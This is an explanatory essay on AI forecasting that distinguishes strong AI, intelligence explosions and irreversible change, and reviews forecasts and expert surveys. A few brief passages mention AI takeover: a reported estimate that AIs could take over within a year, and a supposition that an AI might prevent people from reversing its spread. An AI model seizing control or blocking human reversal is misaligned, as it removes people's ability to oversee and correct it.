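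Headline writers can also replace one claim with another while keeping the date. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei's forecast that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That is close to strong AI, and well short of superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans.

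A forecast can also come to sound more certain as other people repeat it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the group corrected press reports in January 2026, explaining that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

### Refuting one claim by attacking another

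John Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. Bostrom had warned that an intelligence explosion might produce machines far more capable than people, with goals that would be disastrous for humanity. Searle replied that a computer is intelligent only in the eyes of the people who use it, and that it has no beliefs, desires or motives because it isn't conscious. He concluded that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up against humanity on their own.

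This brings Searle's thesis about minds into an argument about ability. Bostrom defined superintelligence by its performance and explicitly left open whether it would be conscious. Good's argument, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes, likewise requires only a machine that designs better machines. A better computer will work even if an unconscious computer designed it, so the explosion could still happen even if Searle was right about consciousness.

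A machine can be dangerous without having motives. A chess program has no desire to win, but it still blocks its opponent's threats because its calculations favour moves that lead to winning. Searle might object that a machine without motives would have no reason to harm anyone, however capable it was, but he accepted that someone could program robots to kill people. His argument excludes machines that really want things, but Bostrom's warning only requires machines that act as if they do.

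A reader of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more ordinary version of the mistake in November 2026. Patel had published an essay on why he expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026) recounts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the reader doubted he had a real job where he used AI every day, because the reader had one and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work.

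The reader's experience is decent evidence that strong AI had not arrived. It is much weaker evidence about Patel's forecast, which depends on AI improving AI over the next four years. To challenge that forecast, the reader would need evidence about AI research in particular, such as agents failing at experiments or each improvement requiring far more resources than the last.

### Taking evidence for one claim as evidence for another

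In January 2026 David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, posted that he had done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Elon Musk replied, "We have entered the Singularity."

Holz's experience shows that AI had made a skilled programmer much more productive, which supports a claim about ability, but only in coding. It doesn't show that each generation of AI was speeding up the next, and Holz could have gone back to writing code by hand. Musk's later reason for saying that the singularity was here was that AI is already superhuman at many things. This is also a claim about ability, and it doesn't establish strong AI, which requires machines to match people at everything.

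Sam Altman's remark in July 2026 that the world was "in the singularity" is hard to classify. If he meant that AI now helps to improve AI, METR's findings at Anthropic support him. But they don't show that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups, which the Vingean claim requires.

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that the same evidence would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose someone gives an accelerating research loop a 20% chance of starting within five years, and then learns that AI writes most of a laboratory's code. They think this news was 95% likely if the loop is coming and 70% likely if it isn't, since AI could become very good at coding either way. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

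0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.25

The chance of a loop rises from 20% to 25%. The news would be much stronger evidence about AI's ability to code.

Careful researchers run into the same difficulty. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and forecasters with good track records ("superforecasters"), set out to learn what they thought about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's forecasts of scores on hard coding problems, junior hiring at technology companies, AI companies' value per employee, and the number of data centres.

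All of these could change a great deal without a loop. The median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, but companies might build that much to make up for slower software progress. The coding question mostly showed that the experts underestimated the models' ability. They expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

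### Defending a bold claim by retreating to a modest one

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move after a type of medieval castle. The lord lives in the bailey, a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend, and retreats to the motte, a fortified mound, when attackers arrive. In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim somebody wants to make, and the motte is a modest one that hardly anybody would dispute. The person defends the modest claim when challenged and returns to the bold one once the critics have gone.

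Altman opens his essay *The Gentle Singularity* by saying that humanity is past the event horizon, the "takeoff" is under way and digital superintelligence is close. But later he writes that the singularity happens bit by bit, as "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", and that exponential progress always looks steep ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve".

The later passages of Altman's essay describe electric light, antibiotics and the mobile phone equally well. If someone objects that life in 2025 looked quite normal for a world past an event horizon, a defender can answer that progress follows a smooth curve, but then the claim is only that technology keeps improving and people get used to it. Altman may not have intended this as a defence, since the essay isn't a reply to anyone. Still, a reader can come away from an argument that shows only that progress is exponential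 believing that superintelligence is close.

Moving to a weaker claim is respectable if the person admits it. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Vinge openly offered a milder version of his claim about unpredictability, so readers could see which version he was defending. Sceptics should be open about this too. Someone who says AI will never transform society, but under pressure defends only the claim that growth can't become infinite, has made the same move as Altman from the sceptical side.

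### What the current forecasts are about

In November 2026, readers could find forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027, full automation around 2040, and AGI in 2050. These dates are for different things.

| Forecaster | Exact milestone | Forecast | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: "a company would rather fire all their human researchers" than do without AI ones, even if it could hire the world's best | Likely in 2027 | Ability in one field, which might start a Vingean loop |
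| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" | 35–65% before 2028 | Strong AI, and somewhat beyond it |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Strong AI |
| The same experts | AI's impact on society at least comparable to that of agriculture | 35% by 2040 | Closest to a Strossian singularity |
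| Ege Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 | Strong AI |
| Ege Erdil | An explosion that produces AIs "more competent than any human expert" | About 20% before 2029 | Vingean Singularity, apart from the failure of prediction |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | The same |

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but it mainly forecasts when AI will be able to replace human AI researchers, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. How the pace of research would change after that is a separate question.

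One forecast extends the recent growth in AI's research judgment along a straight line and gives a date in the second half of 2027. Another extends employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. A third extends the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI can automate and gives late 2027. None of these three allows for automation speeding up research. A fourth, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only explosion occurs, so it assumes the explosion and isn't evidence for one.

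The group's own model includes the effect of automation. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, a figure they drew from METR's work at Anthropic. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Three months before this analysis, the chance of such a speed-up was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model. That is a good reason to expect progress sooner than the model predicted, but also to put limited trust in its new dates.

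The group has also used other milestones. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a median of mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Replacing researchers should be harder than replacing programmers, so the change from mid-2028 to 2027 understates how much his expectations moved.

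The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance by 2039, the experts' 25% point, is about 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' 50% point (2050) and 75% point (2065), or roughly 2057. These are approximations, because the medians of separate questions don't combine exactly.

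The panel had a separate question about AI's impact, which used Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", a ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is noticeably higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so at least some of them must expect AI to transform society before it matches professionals in every field. The scale measures the size of a change, but not whether people could reverse it.

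### How much of the disagreement survives?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than the dates 2040 and 2027 suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they discussed the same event, an explosion before 2029. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the probability at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Evidence four times as likely if the explosion happens by then as if it doesn't would raise Erdil's estimate to around 50%. Patel reports that both men thought their probabilities were close enough to call for serious planning either way.

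Erdil's two numbers are also consistent, since someone can give a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 and still expect full automation to take until 2040 without one. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that by automating remote work he meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely. If he still uses that definition, a machine that does nearly all remote jobs could arrive years before his date without proving him wrong.

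Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about the software-only loop. Erdil described it as better AIs using a fixed stock of computers and data so much more efficiently that progress speeds up many times over before it fades, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He gave that a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks such an acceleration is likely once AI has fully automated AI research, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly afterwards. He thought full automation was slightly more likely than not in 2027. In the introduction, Patel says more briefly that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year.

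Accounting for the different milestones does not narrow the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's. The panel's milestone is AI better than nine in ten professionals, which is a lower standard of ability than the AI Futures Project's milestone of AI better than the top experts. Yet the AI Futures Project gives its harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel gives its easier one about a 20% chance by 2039.

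The panel's question does also require that the AI be on sale, that it cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, and that more than half the panel agree that it exists. A laboratory might keep such a system to itself. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But secrecy and cost would probably explain a delay of only a few years, and the delay here is more than a decade.

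Timing may explain part of the gap. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic. Its forecast was already lagging on one measure. The median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. A large disagreement would probably remain if the panel answered today.

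Past accuracy can't yet show which forecasters are right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI compared people's forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups largely agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores will lead to.

Other forecasts concern different events, and Mowshowitz (2026) sensibly titles one section of *Quickly, There's No Time* "Time Until What?" He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. A permanent takeover would be a Strossian singularity, and "could" is weaker than "probably will", so this forecast can't go on the same timeline as the others without further work.

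### Surveys that ask about the claims separately

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey to ask about both human-level AI and an intelligence explosion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the responses of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They conducted the survey in October 2023. About 15% of the people they contacted took part, and most questions went to only some of the participants.

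They asked when human-level AI would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is more demanding than strong AI because it includes physical work and cost. They also asked how likely an argument for the explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and within five years this could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

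| Question | Answer in 2023 | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| When will machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2047 | 1,714 |
| When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2116 | 774 |
| Is the explosion argument broadly correct? | About an even chance (41–60%) | 299 |
| Will technological progress be explosive within 2 years of machines doing every task? | 20% | 298 |
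| Within 30 years? | 80% | 297 |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans within 2 years of that point? | 10% | 281 |
| Within 30 years? | 60% | 282 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The median answers to the questions about an intelligence explosion did not change, and since 2016 only one of them has, from 50% to 60%. After a year of surprising progress, the researchers evidently saw reason to revise when machines would match people, but little reason to revise what would happen next.

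Merging the claims would badly misrepresent these answers. If there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, and a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of its arrival, the chance of both is only about 10%. This assumes that the chance of explosive progress doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives, which Grace and colleagues did not ask about. A newspaper that merged the claims might report that experts expect the singularity by 2047.

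The 69-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is a reason to be cautious about all such dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The order and wording of the questions may account for much of the difference. Even with identical definitions, people who gave a year for each probability put human-level AI 17 years away, and people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The gap between those two answers is larger than the gap between Erdil's date and the AI Futures Project's.

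Some of the forecasts have already failed. The researchers thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal. Within about three years, AI systems had solved one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, and helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey is now more useful for showing that experts separate the claims than for predicting when any of them will come true.

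Researchers were already separating the claims a decade before that. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence to follow, but most did not expect it quickly. They gave it a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance of arriving within 30.

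Newer studies are smaller or cover less ground. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters specifically about acceleration. The experts gave a 20% chance, and the superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would be three times as fast by 2029. Anthropic's recent progress, at 1.9 times its earlier pace, makes both figures look low, though one company's pace is not the whole field's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* covers AGI and superintelligence separately and reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after.

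The 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, from August and September 2025, show that people can use the terms interchangeably and still distinguish the ideas. The researchers they interviewed used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" to mean much the same thing, and nearly all described an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research. Only two clearly rejected recursive self-improvement. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power, and one researcher at a leading company expected gradual change. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

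Even the definition that the interviewers read out combined two incompatible ideas. It described AI producing better AI "faster and better than the last time", with exponential growth as the result, but in exponential growth every doubling takes the same amount of time. So two people could accept the definition while expecting very different futures.

The two steps are easy to keep apart in plain English. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does so in its title, where "triggers" allows for automation without an explosion. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

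### Rewriting "the singularity will happen by 2030"

A forecast that anyone can check needs a threshold, a deadline, a probability and a test, all fixed in advance so that nobody can switch to an easier claim later. "The singularity will happen by 2030" has only a deadline, and an ambiguous one, because "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year. The forecasts below use 31 December 2030 as the deadline.

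| Claim | Threshold | Probability by 31 December 2030 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | One AI system works at least as well as the median professional in 48 of 50 occupations | 40% | An independent body picks the occupations at random from all those that need no physical work. Judges compare three months of work without knowing who did it |
| Vingean Singularity | AI does at least 90% of the research at a leading laboratory, three doublings of its software's efficiency in a row each take less time than the one before, the resulting AI beats the best experts in nearly every field, and forecasters can no longer predict the next year | 17% | Auditors time the doublings on a fixed set of computers. Top experts compete with the AI. Forecasters give 90% ranges for 20 measures of technology and the economy, and fewer than 10 results fall inside |
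| New Strossian singularity | Most people depend on a new technology, and giving it up within 30 years would kill a tenth of the population or halve average income | 7% | Hospitals, banks, power companies and food suppliers in ten countries try to work without it for a month. Independent economists then estimate the cost of giving it up for good |

The probabilities are judgments, and another careful person could reach quite different ones. The figure for strong AI lies between the AI Futures Project's high estimate and the expert panel's low one. It is based largely on how fast AI is improving and partly on its continuing failures at open-ended work. The threshold allows two failures in 50 because a trial of that size will produce a few wrong verdicts by chance.

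The Vingean figure combines three steps. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes over research and the loop then speeds up through three doublings, a 70% chance that this produces AI better than the best experts in nearly every field, and a 60% chance that prediction then fails. The product is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 17%. The first two steps alone give 28%, which is between Erdil's figure and Kokotajlo's, although theirs have an earlier deadline. The doublings count only once AI does nearly all the research, to exclude the initial speed-up from automation, which could be mistaken for a loop.

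Forecasters could pass the test of prediction by giving ranges so wide that no outcome would surprise them, such as economic growth between minus 50% and plus 5,000%. The test should therefore also count prediction as having failed if the typical range becomes too wide for a government or company to plan with.

The Strossian figure is the lowest because dependence takes time. If a Vingean Singularity happens by the deadline, there is perhaps a 30% chance that people will already be unable to go back, mostly because the AI itself might prevent them. If it doesn't happen, there is perhaps a 2% chance that some new technology will make going back impossible within the four years. Weighting these by 17% and 83% gives about 7%. A deadline of 2100 could easily reverse the order and make the Strossian claim the most likely, since societies would have decades to become dependent on new technologies,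 which need not involve superhuman intelligence.

A single probability can't replace the three in the table. The chance that all three claims come true by 2030 is at most 7%, the probability of the least likely one. The chance that at least one comes true is between 40% and 64%, depending on how much they overlap. Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the table while one calls the singularity by 2030 very unlikely, meaning all three claims, and the other calls it about as likely as not, meaning at least one.

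Suppose that in January 2031 strong AI has passed its test and the other two claims have failed. Under the original sentence, believers could say the singularity had happened while critics said it hadn't. The rewritten forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The probabilities in the table would score 0.36, 0.03 and 0.005. Someone who had been 90% confident of each claim would score 0.01, 0.81 and 0.81, which is better on strong AI and much worse on the other two.
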